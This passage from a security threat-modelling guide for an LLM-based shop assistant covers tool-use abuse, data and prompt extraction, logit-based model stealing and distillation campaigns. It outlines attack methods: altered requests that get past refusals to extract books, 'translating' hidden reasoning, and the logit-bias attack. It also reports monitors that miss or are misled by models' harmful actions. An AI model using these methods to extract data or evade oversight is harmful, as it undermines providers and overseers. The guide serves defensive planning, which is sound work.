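Suppose the shop issues 400 refunds a day and one employee has to approve them all. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the employee would have 72 seconds for each, and almost every request would be legitimate. If only refunds above $50 needed approval, and there were 30 of these a day, the employee would have time to open the order and read the conversation. The shop could test the approval step by adding a few requests that break the rules and counting how many the employee approves.

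An attentive employee can still be misled. OWASP's list of risks for agents, as Microsoft summarises it, includes abusing people's trust to obtain unsafe approvals. If the approval screen shows the model's explanation of a refund, the employee may be relying on a false account. The screen should show the order, the amount and the customer's past refunds, all taken directly from the shop's records.

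An automated check can reduce the number of requests that reach a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks actions before they run. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code prompts the user. Anthropic tested this classifier on the records of three incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of those by an internal research model. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier's instructions allowed.

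A separate monitor that reads records after the event flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the internal model's run, however, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it. A provider that uses such a monitor could run it both with and without the model's reasoning.

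### What goes in the tool inventory

The inventory records six things about each tool:

- Action: what the tool does and which arguments come from the model.
- Identity: the account it runs under.
- Data reached: everything that account can read or change through the tool, including data the task doesn't need.
- Reversibility: whether someone can undo the action, and for how long.
- Spending limit: the most it can spend per call, per person and per day. For a tool that spends no money, this can be a number of messages or records.
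- Approval rule: which calls wait for a person, and who that person is.

Teams can easily misjudge whether an action is reversible. PocketOS had backups, but the request that deleted the database made them unavailable too. If the same credential can delete both the data and the backup, the inventory shouldn't list the deletion as reversible. When an action can't be undone, a delay may help. Abdelwahab's advice is to "make the destructive thing slow". The shop, for example, could hold each refund for an hour before paying it.

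This is the inventory for the support assistant as it works now:

| | Order lookup | Refund | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Reads any order whose number the model supplies | Pays back an amount the model supplies | Sends the model's text to an address the model supplies |
| Identity | Shared service account | Shared service account | The shop's account with its email service |
| Data reached | Every customer's orders and addresses | Every order's payment record | Anything in the model's input |
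| Reversibility | None once the customer has seen the details | Poor, because the customer has to return the money | None |
| Spending limit | No limit on the number of lookups | 200 dollars per refund, with no limit on the number | No limit on the number of emails |
| Approval rule | None | None | None |

The shop should also list images in replies, which aren't tools but can send data out.

### The tool-use entry for the support assistant

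The injection and poisoning entries cover attacks that misuse these tools, so this entry covers harm that happens without an attacker. As before, the controls are planned.

| | Ambiguous request | Reckless workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | None | None |
| Way in | A customer's message could refer to more than one item (step 1) | A tool rejects a call, and the model's next output tries another way (steps 6 and 7) |
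| Conditions | Nobody confirms the item or amount, and nothing prevents a repeated refund | The 200-dollar limit covers each refund separately, and the order lookup accepts any number |
| Effect | The shop refunds the wrong item or pays twice | The shop pays a large refund in parts, or a customer sees a stranger's order |
| Cross-reference | None | Extraction |
| Main controls | Show the customer the item and amount, and continue only when they press a button. Refund each item once | Require approval once a customer's refunds exceed 50 dollars in a day. Return only the customer's own orders |
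| Supporting controls | Hold each refund for an hour so that staff can cancel it | After two rejected calls, pass the conversation to an employee |
| Test | Send the same refund call twice, as if after a timeout. The customer must receive one payment | Request two refunds of 40 dollars for one customer. The second must wait for approval |
| What remains | A customer may confirm the wrong item without reading | An employee may approve a refund without checking it |

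The confirmation button helps honest customers correct a misunderstanding, but dishonest customers would press it anyway, so the refund tool still has to check the shop's rules.

The 50-dollar allowance applies to each customer, so a fault that affected hundreds of conversations could still be expensive. The shop therefore caps unapproved refunds at 2,000 dollars a day in total, after which an employee must approve every request. The payments lead can then accept a definite sum as residual risk. On a busy day, though, legitimate refunds could use up the cap by noon and leave the employee with hundreds of requests to approve, so the shop should compare the cap with its normal refunds before settling on it.

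## Extraction: recovering training data, hidden prompts, documents and models

The support assistant can give something away without calling a tool, because a reply may contain another customer's ticket or part of the system prompt. Extraction covers these leaks as well as the copying of the model itself. It makes sense to divide the class by what the attacker takes, since the victim and the useful controls differ each time:

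| What the attacker takes | Access needed | Method in outline | Who suffers | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training text | Queries | Supply the start of a text and ask for the rest | Authors, or people the text describes | Training on private or copyrighted text |
| Membership of the training set | Queries, preferably with probabilities | Check whether the model predicts a record unusually well | People with a sensitive link to the data | Training on records about people |
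| System prompt and tool descriptions | Queries | Ask for them, or for a summary or translation | The provider | Secrets in the prompt |
| Retrieved documents | Queries | Ask about a subject that someone else's document covers | The document's owner and anyone it describes | A search that ignores permissions |
| Stored embeddings | A copy of the index or a backup | Look for text that produces the same numbers | The same people | Weaker protection for embeddings than for text |
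| Parameters | Queries that return detailed scores | Calculate them from many scores | The model's developer | An API that reveals or adjusts scores |
| Abilities | Very many queries, or bought transcripts | Train another model on the answers | The model's developer | Access to a capable model |

Planted instructions can also make a product leak data, but the shop files those chains under prompt injection.

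### Memorised text and membership

Language models memorise a small part of their training data closely enough to repeat it. The usual test is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and told it to continue word for word. Two of the models refused, so the researchers had a program repeat the request with random changes to spelling and word order until one version worked. They then kept asking for more. These are their results for the first Harry Potter book, counting only long passages that matched almost exactly:

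| Model | Altered requests before it complied | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Most books were much harder to extract. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books, mainly ones another model was known to have memorised heavily, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. They used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models. All four models are now old, but the method still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, three months after the researchers warned the companies.

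Newer measures of memorisation estimate how many queries an attacker would need to recover a passage, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). A provider that trains its own model could compare that estimate with its query limits. The paper also cites evidence that, among similar languages, models tend to memorise more from those with less training data. A provider that tests only in English could therefore underestimate how much its model has memorised.

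Membership inference is a different attack, in which the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on letters to its patients. If the model predicts a letter to a certain person much better than it predicts similar letters, that person was probably a patient. The attacker needs the comparison because a model can predict common text well even if that text wasn't in its training data.

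The shop can't change what its supplier's model has memorised, but fine-tuning a model on tickets would create the same problem with the shop's own data. With retrieval, the server can check who may read a passage before the model receives it. It can't do that for memorised tickets, so the shop should keep tickets out of fine-tuning.

### Why a system prompt should hold no secrets

The server sends the system prompt with every request, so any reply could repeat it. Telling the model to keep the prompt confidential only adds an instruction that it may not follow. A filter that looks for the prompt's exact wording will miss a paraphrase or a translation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who recovered Claude's hidden reasoning by telling the model to "translate" it into other languages, and the same method could work on a system prompt.

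The provider should therefore write the prompt as if customers will read it. Suppose the shop's prompt contains a discount code for customers with serious complaints. Anyone who extracts the code could post it online for others to use. If the prompt contained the service account's password, an attacker might be able to read orders without using the assistant. The server can store both secrets and decide when to use them, so the model never needs to receive either.

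Business rules are harder to keep secret. If the prompt says customers needn't return items worth less than 20 dollars, a dishonest customer who learns this could make one 19-dollar claim after another. Removing the rule from the prompt would delay this, but customers could still discover the threshold by trying different amounts. Limiting such claims in the refund tool would work whether or not customers know the rule.

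Tool descriptions need the same review. The refund tool's description has to say that the tool takes an order number and an amount, but it doesn't need to include the payment server's address or options that the assistant never uses.

### Retrieved documents and stored embeddings

A customer can extract someone else's ticket from the support assistant, even without trying to, by asking about the same subject. For example, someone who reports a broken lamp may get a reply that draws on a stranger's ticket about the same lamp and includes the stranger's name and address.

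The limit that the shop already plans for its search would prevent this, as long as the server applies it during the search itself. Two other designs are weaker:

- The server could give the model every relevant passage and tell it not to reveal other people's details. The details would already be in the model's input, and one bad reply would leak them.
- The server could search everything and discard forbidden passages afterwards. This keeps them from the model, but if the five closest passages all belong to strangers, the customer gets no help even when their own ticket was sixth.

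A ticket may also contain internal staff notes that the customer can't normally see. The nightly job should index only the messages that the customer could open in the ticket system. It also has to update permissions, because if staff move a ticket to another account, the index may keep showing it to the wrong customer until the next run.

These restrictions also block access to useful fixes in other customers' old tickets. Support staff can make up for much of this by writing help pages that describe common fixes without the customers' details.

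Embeddings need protection too, because an attacker can use them to reconstruct the original text, which is called embedding inversion. The attacker can train a model on pairs of texts and embeddings, or embed many guesses and keep the ones whose embeddings are closest to the stolen embedding. The shop's embedding model is public, so an attacker could download it and produce as many pairs as they needed. The recovered text may be only approximate, but it could still reveal a name or the subject of a complaint.

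The shop's index stores each passage beside its embedding, so someone who steals the whole index can read the text directly. Inversion becomes useful to an attacker when the shop shares embeddings without the text, perhaps with an outside analytics company, because someone assumed they were anonymous. The shop should give embeddings the same access rules as the tickets.

When staff delete a ticket, the deletion has to reach every copy. If the index stores the ticket's number with each passage and embedding, the nightly job can find and remove them all. Copies may also remain in the shop's logs for 30 days, in backups, and with the model's supplier for as long as the contract allows. After restoring a backup, the shop would have to repeat any deletions made since the backup was created. A fine-tuned model is the hardest case because nobody can look up a ticket number in its weights. The shop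 would probably have to retrain it without that ticket.

### How output scores reveal a model's size

Before a language model produces a token, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Its last layer gets these scores by multiplying a matrix, W, by a shorter list of numbers called the hidden state:

scores = W × hidden state

The length of the hidden state is the model's hidden dimension, *h*. W has one row for each token and *h* columns. A real model may have 100,000 tokens and a few thousand hidden numbers, but the same algebra works for an invented model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two:

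| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1: hidden state (1, 2) | Prompt 2: hidden state (3, 1) | Prompt 3: hidden state (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| order | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| parcel | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| lamp | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

For "lamp" on the first prompt, the score is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0. An attacker who sees only the scores, not W or the hidden states, can still notice that the third column of scores equals the second minus the first. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, because the model computes every score from two hidden numbers. The attacker can conclude that the hidden dimension is two.

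If the attacker collects the score vectors as the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = W × H, where the columns of H are the hidden states. The rank of Q, which is the number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed *h*. It equals *h* if the prompts are varied enough and W has rank *h*, so the attacker can normally find the dimension from slightly more than *h* full score vectors.

Computers round their numbers, so real columns never combine so neatly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* by using singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction. When they tested an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the singular values dropped sharply at almost exactly the 2,048th.

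An attacker can learn most of the information in W from the same scores, but not its exact numbers. In the example, doubling the first column of W and halving the first number in every hidden state would leave every score unchanged. The attacker can therefore recover W only up to transformations of this kind.

### What the 2024 attack achieved

Commercial APIs did not return full score vectors, so Carlini and colleagues combined two features that some of them offered. One returned log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the most likely next tokens. The other, logit bias, let developers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens.

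OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for the top five tokens. The researchers used logit bias to push four tokens into the top five, next to a fifth used for comparison. From each of the four log probabilities, they subtracted the known bias and the comparison token's log probability, which gave the token's original score relative to the comparison token. They repeated this with other tokens until they had enough scores for the calculation.

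With OpenAI's permission, they tested five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the hidden dimension | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct, including 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The researchers did not publish the GPT-3.5 dimensions, at OpenAI's request. They estimated the cost of extracting some layers but did not extract them. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

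The researchers had stolen one layer, but they saw no immediate practical use for it and knew of no obvious way to reach deeper layers. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends the analysis and shows that the scores can also reveal a narrow layer beneath the last one, if the model has one.

The attack is a reason to review API options together when writing a threat model. It cost about ten times less when an attacker could use logit bias and log probabilities together, so a provider could allow either one but not both in the same request. Removing log probabilities alone would not have stopped the attack, because the researchers could still recover scores by adjusting the bias and watching which token the model chose.

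### Distillation: copying abilities without the parameters

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on the answers of another. The student can learn to do the same tasks without containing any of the original's parameters, whereas Carlini's attack recovers real parameters but doesn't produce a working model. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

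Anthropic has published several accounts of this in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports. Anthropic gave much higher figures in September:

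| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No figure given |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 during one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

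The different periods make it hard to compare the companies. Alibaba's two totals also overlap in time, so they can't be added together.

According to Anthropic, the companies mainly wanted Claude's written reasoning, along with its coding and tool use. One company tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning, and then used the successful techniques on a larger scale. Some companies bought transcripts from resellers who had saved other people's conversations, so limits on the companies' own accounts would not have stopped them.

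In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which called distillation the core of those companies' AI development. China's commerce ministry rejected the US accusations as groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common practice and said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

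Anthropic and the US agencies also accept distillation as a legitimate technique, so that defence doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind its counts. The counts also don't measure how much of a student model's ability came from Claude. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role across China's AI sector.

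The September account also matters to companies that only use other people's models. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, including confidential documents and working passwords. A shop that bought one of those services could have sent its tickets to a company it had no contract with.

### Limits on queries and output detail

OWASP recommends limiting queries for each user and for all users together. In its example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about seven days at one query a minute, which gives the provider time to notice. But with only a per-user limit, an attacker with 5,000 accounts could finish in two minutes.

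Even a strict limit on each user's requests may not slow a large campaign. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to Anthropic. That averages fewer than 860 per account, or less than one a minute. Anthropic therefore also looks for signs that accounts are linked, such as shared payment methods and thousands of similar prompts. The US agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance.

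A provider can also make each answer less useful to an attacker by withholding probabilities, which most customers never need, or by returning a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese-language article by 许, reports that when Anthropic tested summaries, a student model trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Without the student's score before training, it isn't clear how much it still learned from the summaries.

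Attackers found a way to recover the full text of Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude's API returns a coded reference to that reasoning, which lets the model use it later in the conversation. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into readable reasoning. Anthropic has since stopped many API accounts from editing the messages that come before the reasoning, and it applies this restriction to every API account on its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

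In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Some developers had to change their software, and the filters can block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. A service with a million legitimate requests a day could still have hundreds blocked.

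The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This seems risky for an ordinary product, because customers suspected by mistake would receive worse answers without knowing it.

These measures do little to protect the shop's tickets, because a single question can reveal a stranger's address, even if the reply includes no probabilities or reasoning.

### The extraction entry for the support assistant

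The shop writes one entry for tickets and another for the system prompt. As in the earlier entries, the controls are planned.

| | Another customer's ticket | System prompt and tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Any signed-in customer, including one who asks an innocent question | A signed-in customer |
| Way in | The search returns a stranger's passage, and the reply repeats it (steps 3 to 8) | The customer asks for the instructions, and the reply reveals them (steps 1 to 8) |
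| Conditions | The search covers everyone's tickets, and passages from deleted tickets may remain in the index | The model receives the prompt with every request |
| Effect | A stranger learns a customer's name, address or complaint | The customer learns the shop's rules and tools, and any secret in the prompt |
| Cross-reference | None | None |
| Main controls | Search only the customer's own tickets and public help pages. Delete a ticket's passages and embeddings with the ticket | Keep passwords, discount codes and personal details out of the prompt. Enforce refund rules in the tool |
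| Supporting controls | Leave staff notes out of the index, and protect embeddings and backups like tickets | Have a second person review every change to the prompt |
| Test | Put an invented phrase in one test account's ticket and search for it from another. Then delete the ticket, run the nightly job and search from both accounts. No search may return it | Put a fake password in a test copy of the prompt. The automated check must reject it |
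| What remains | A customer's own ticket may contain someone else's details, such as the address for a gift | A persistent customer will probably learn the prompt |

The first test checks the search results directly, because a model might not mention a passage it has received. A supplier's evidence that its model resists extraction can't replace this test. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that security conclusions about a model don't automatically apply to the retrieval system around it.

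The shop doesn't own the language model, so theft of its weights is the supplier's risk. The chat window returns only text, without scores, and has no logit bias setting, so a customer can't use it for Carlini's attack. The shop records these reasons and will reassess them if it fine-tunes a model or offers its own API.

Distillation would also mainly harm the supplier, but if someone used the shop's assistant as a free route to the model, the shop would pay for every query and the supplier might suspend its account. Anthropic says distillers also use stolen API keys, so the shop should both limit messages in the chat and set a spending limit on its key.

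If an intruder broke into the supplier's systems and copied only the model's weights, the shop's customers would lose nothing. But the intruder might also copy stored inputs, which could include tickets, and the shop would then have to find out which customers were affected. The shop's threat model should therefore include the supplier's logs, even though the shop doesn't control the servers that hold them.

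## Deciding which attack classes apply to a product

The support assistant has entries under all four attack classes because it reads outsiders' text, depends on other companies' models and software, takes actions and stores private data. A simpler product may not need all four. Before writing any entries, the team uses the system description to decide whether each class applies and records the decisions in the applicability table.

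The OWASP AI Exchange narrows a catalogue of threats in two steps: the team asks whether the product's design makes an attack possible, and then whether the result would do any harm that matters. For example, an attack that recovers training data needs no controls if the data aren't sensitive. The guide mentions many cases of companies protecting themselves against threats that didn't really matter to them.

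### The questions and what each answer switches on

The guide groups its questions by type of harm, so some of them come up several times. This table merges the repeats, keeps roughly the guide's order and gives the answers for the support assistant:

| Question | Support assistant | What the answer switches on |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model generative? | Yes, the language model is | Direct prompt injection, if an attacker can type to the model and its output could do harm |
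| Who trains or fine-tunes it? | Outside developers | Supply chain poisoning, through a model that someone corrupted before the shop obtained it |
| Does the product insert data into the model's input? | Yes: passages, tool results and a system prompt | Indirect prompt injection, if outsiders can influence the data. Poisoning and extraction of the stored data |
| Who runs the model? | The supplier runs the language model, and the shop runs the embedding model | Supply chain poisoning, through tampering with the installed model |
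| Can the model trigger actions? | Yes: order lookups, refunds and emails | Tool-use abuse, and worse effects from injection and poisoning |
| Can it reach sensitive data and send them to an attacker? | Yes, through emails and images | Data theft by prompt injection, with a cross-reference to extraction |
| Is any of the data sensitive? | Yes: tickets, orders and runbooks | Extraction |

The team should answer separately for each model in the product, or the shop could forget the embedding model on its own server.

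No answer to the training question switches poisoning off. The answer only changes which checks fall to the provider and which to its supplier.

Two of the questions need a broader reading than the guide gives them. The guide asks about actions mainly because they make an attacker's manipulation more harmful, and it excludes ordinary model errors. A team that followed it exactly could miss the risk of a model refunding a customer twice after an unclear request. Tool-use abuse should therefore apply to any product whose model can trigger actions, even if no attacker could reach the model.

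The question about inserted data covers text the system adds to the input, but users can also paste in untrusted text. Someone who copies an email into a chat window may also copy instructions they never noticed.

### The applicability table for four products

The same questions give different results for other designs. The support assistant appears here as it works now, without its planned controls, next to three other invented products:

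- Plain chatbot: A garden centre's website answers visitors' questions about plants. The server sends a fixed system prompt and the visitor's messages to a hosted model and displays the reply as plain text. Visitors have no accounts, and the prompt contains nothing confidential.
- Coding agent: A software company sells an agent that runs on each developer's computer and uses a hosted model. It has a shell, which lets it run any command the developer could type, and it installs packages without asking. It also searches an index of all the customer's code.
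- Letter-drafting model: A company fine-tunes an open-weight model on letters from several clinics and runs it on its own servers. Clinic staff paste in their notes and edit the draft that comes back. The model has no tools.

| | Plain chatbot | Support assistant | Coding agent | Letter-drafting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Applies: anyone can get an offensive reply and publish it | Applies: customers can type to a model that issues refunds | Applies: a user may try to run commands that their employer has forbidden | Excluded: staff who want an abusive letter can write one themselves |
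| Indirect prompt injection | Applies: a visitor may paste in a web page, though only their own answer changes | Applies: outsiders can write tickets | Applies: code, web pages and command results can contain instructions | Applies: staff may paste in a patient's email that alters the draft |
| Supply chain poisoning | Applies: the centre can't inspect the model's training data, and its server uses outside packages | Applies: outsiders can put false facts in tickets, and the shop uses outside models and packages | Applies: the agent itself installs outside packages | Applies: clinics supply the training letters, and an outside developer supplies the original weights |
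| Tool-use abuse | Excluded: no software acts on the model's output | Applies: refunds and emails need no approval | Applies: a command can delete files or use a saved password | Excluded: the output is text in an editor, and no software acts on it |
| Extraction | Excluded: the prompt isn't confidential, and the centre has added no documents or training data | Applies: one customer's question can retrieve another's ticket | Applies: a developer can ask about code they aren't allowed to open | Applies: the model may repeat letters from another clinic |

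Three of these products could use the same hosted model, so their differences come from what each company built around it. A backdoor in that model could make the garden centre's chatbot give bad advice, but it could make the coding agent run a program on a developer's computer.

Saying that an attack class applies only means that the team has to write an entry for it and rate it. The chatbot's entry for indirect injection may be two lines long, because a visitor who pastes in a misleading web page affects nobody else. The letter-drafting company needs a longer entry, because a wrong sentence could end up in a patient's medical record.

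A general statement about risk isn't enough to fill a cell, as extraction from the letter-drafting model shows. The OWASP AI Exchange describes membership inference as typically a low or negligible risk for generative models, but recommends that providers consider the attack when membership is itself sensitive, as with a training set of criminal records. Membership of a set of clinic letters is also sensitive, so the company should test its own model before ruling out the attack.

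### How to justify an exclusion

The OWASP AI Exchange describes a case in which a company doesn't have to treat the risk of indirect prompt injection. The company's only worry is that its data might leak, and its agent has no way to send data to an attacker, such as by email, so the attack "remains theoretical".

According to the same guide, a reply can send data out through an image, as in EchoLeak, or through an ordinary link if the user clicks it, and a product with retrieval doesn't need any tools for this to happen.

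This advice is consistent, but a team could easily remember the example and forget the warning. For example, an engineering firm might have an assistant that searches its contracts and answers employees' questions. The assistant has no tools and displays replies as plain text. The team might exclude data theft by injection, reasoning that the assistant can't send email.

Six months later, a web developer switches the display to Markdown so tables are easier to read. The assistant still can't send email, so nobody revisits the exclusion. But an instruction hidden in a contractor's document can now make an employee's browser send confidential prices to a stranger.

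The team had recorded a true fact, but the theft was impossible for a different reason. An exclusion should include the fact that rules out the attack and the change that would make the exclusion invalid. The team could have written, "Excluded, because the browser displays replies as plain text and loads nothing from them. Reopen if anyone changes the display or adds a tool."

That fact is an assumption, so someone has to check it. A test could display a prepared reply containing an image hosted on the firm's own test server and confirm that the server receives no request. This test would have failed the day the developer switched on Markdown. It should also include a bare web address, since some programs automatically turn these into links.

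The exclusion also covers only data theft. The firm still needs an entry for false answers, such as a misstated contract deadline.

These are the exclusions from the applicability table, followed by some narrower ones for the support assistant:

| Product | Excluded | Fact it rests on | Change that would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | Tool-use abuse | The server only displays the model's output | Someone adds a tool, or switches on one that the supplier offers, such as web search |
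| Plain chatbot | Extraction | The product holds no confidential text | Someone adds documents, customer accounts or a secret to the prompt |
| Letter-drafting model | Direct prompt injection | Only clinic staff can use it, and they read every draft | Patients get access, or letters go out unread |
| Letter-drafting model | Tool-use abuse | No software acts on the drafts | Someone connects the editor to email or to the appointment system |
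| Support assistant | Injection through images | The chat accepts only text, and the nightly job ignores attachments | Customers can send photographs |
| Support assistant | Poisoned fine-tuning data | The shop doesn't fine-tune any model | Someone trains a model on old tickets |
| Support assistant | Theft of model parameters through output scores | Customers receive only text | The shop offers an API that returns scores |

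Most of the changes in the last column are ordinary product improvements, and whoever makes one may never have read the threat model. The shop can add a question to its approval form for new features: "Does this feature change any fact in the exclusions list?"

Some common reasons don't justify excluding an attack class. A threat still applies when "the supplier deals with it", and the provider needs evidence from the supplier. "Nobody would bother" is a judgement about likelihood, so it belongs in the rating. It can also stop being true without any change to the product, for instance when the shop starts selling more expensive goods.

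### How the four classes compare with published catalogues

A team can check its table against published catalogues to find threats that it missed. In Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), the consultancy reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or just tick boxes. The main catalogues have different purposes:

- NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, separates generative AI from predictive AI, which classifies things or makes forecasts. It leaves out failures that involve no attacker.
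- ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, describes attacks as tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage) and techniques (how they do it).
- OWASP's 2026 list ranks ten risks for applications built on language models.
- OWASP's agentic list covers ten risks for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce it with real incidents.
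- Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act names five categories that providers of high-risk AI systems must address where appropriate. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives them as data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws.

ATLAS is too detailed to fit in a table beside the others. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, it had 84 techniques in November 2025, up from 66 a month earlier. The rest compare roughly as follows, with OWASP's 2026 ranks in brackets as SC Media reports them:

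| | NIST, generative AI | OWASP 2026 list | OWASP agentic list | Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Direct and indirect injection | Prompt injection (1) | Agent goal hijack | Not named |
| Supply chain poisoning | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain (4), data and model poisoning (5), vector and embedding weaknesses (9) | Agentic supply chain, memory and context poisoning | Data poisoning, model poisoning |
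| Tool-use abuse | Only when an attacker hijacks the agent | Excessive agency (3) | Tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, human-agent trust exploitation, rogue agents | Not named |
| Extraction | Extraction of prompts, data and models, membership inference | Sensitive information disclosure (2), hidden context exposure (8), vector and embedding weaknesses (9) | No separate entry | Confidentiality attacks |
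| Evasion | Indexed under predictive AI only | No separate entry | No separate entry | Adversarial examples or model evasion |
| Resource exhaustion | Increased computation | Unbounded consumption (6) | No separate entry | Not named |
| Unsafe output handling | Described as a practice that makes attacks possible | Improper output handling (10) | Unexpected code execution | Not named |
| Model flaws | Only flaws that an attacker can exploit | Misinformation (7), in part | Rogue agents, in part | Model flaws |

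Two entries on the agentic list have no row because they mainly concern products with several agents. In insecure inter-agent communication, an attacker forges a message from one agent to another. In cascading failures, one agent's error spreads to the others. A provider can classify the forged message as prompt injection if it contains instructions, and record the spread of the error as an effect.

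Prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's list. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act doesn't mention it, but the Act's phrase about inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" could cover it. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also place jailbreaks closer to the Act's idea of cybersecurity than to its idea of robustness. They point out that the Act's list isn't exhaustive, so a provider can't exclude a threat just because the Act doesn't name it.

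Tool-use abuse is harder to place under the Act. Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 5 as covering deliberate attacks and paragraph 4 as covering unintentional errors and faults. On that reading, a high-risk product that made a double payment after an unclear request would fall under paragraph 4. A provider that checked its threat model only against paragraph 5 might conclude that the Act doesn't cover such accidents.

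The catalogues also classify some incidents differently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use an attack through the GitHub connector as an example of a supply chain vulnerability. In the version Willison describes, the attacker plants instructions in a public problem report, so the attack counts as prompt injection under the filing rule. The provider can keep its own classification and add a column with the other catalogue's name for the threat.

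OWASP has already mapped its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, in an appendix that records which version of each framework it used, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) from the security company Invicti. Invicti also explains that OWASP's language model list covers a model that works as a component inside an application, while its agentic list covers one that can act. The garden centre therefore needs only the language model list, but the shop and the coding agent's provider need both.

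ATLAS is more useful once the team has chosen its classes and wants to trace particular attacks. MITRE (2026) used it to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and identify the techniques that attackers depend on, which it calls chokepoints. The shop could look for its own chokepoints by comparing its entries. The search across everyone's tickets appears under injection, poisoning and extraction, so restricting it would interrupt attacks in all three classes.

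### When to add evasion

The four classes leave out some threats that other catalogues include, and a product may need extra rows for them. One is evasion, in which an attacker changes an input so that a model misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed limit signs.

Evasion differs from prompt injection because the altered input contains no instructions. Hiding an instruction in a CV is injection, but padding the CV with invisible keywords to raise its score is evasion.

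A provider should include evasion in the threat model when a model sorts, scores or approves things and someone could gain from a wrong result. The OWASP AI Exchange contrasts a spam filter, which spammers want to fool, with a model that diagnoses skin disease from a photograph. Patients normally want a correct diagnosis, but if they could claim compensation for a skin disease caused by a restaurant's food, someone might paint their skin to get a false one.

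The support assistant makes no such decisions now, but the shop plans to use a classifier to filter incoming tickets for injected instructions. The people whose emails it blocks would gain from fooling it, so the shop should add evasion to its threat model when it installs the filter.

### When to add resource exhaustion and unsafe output handling

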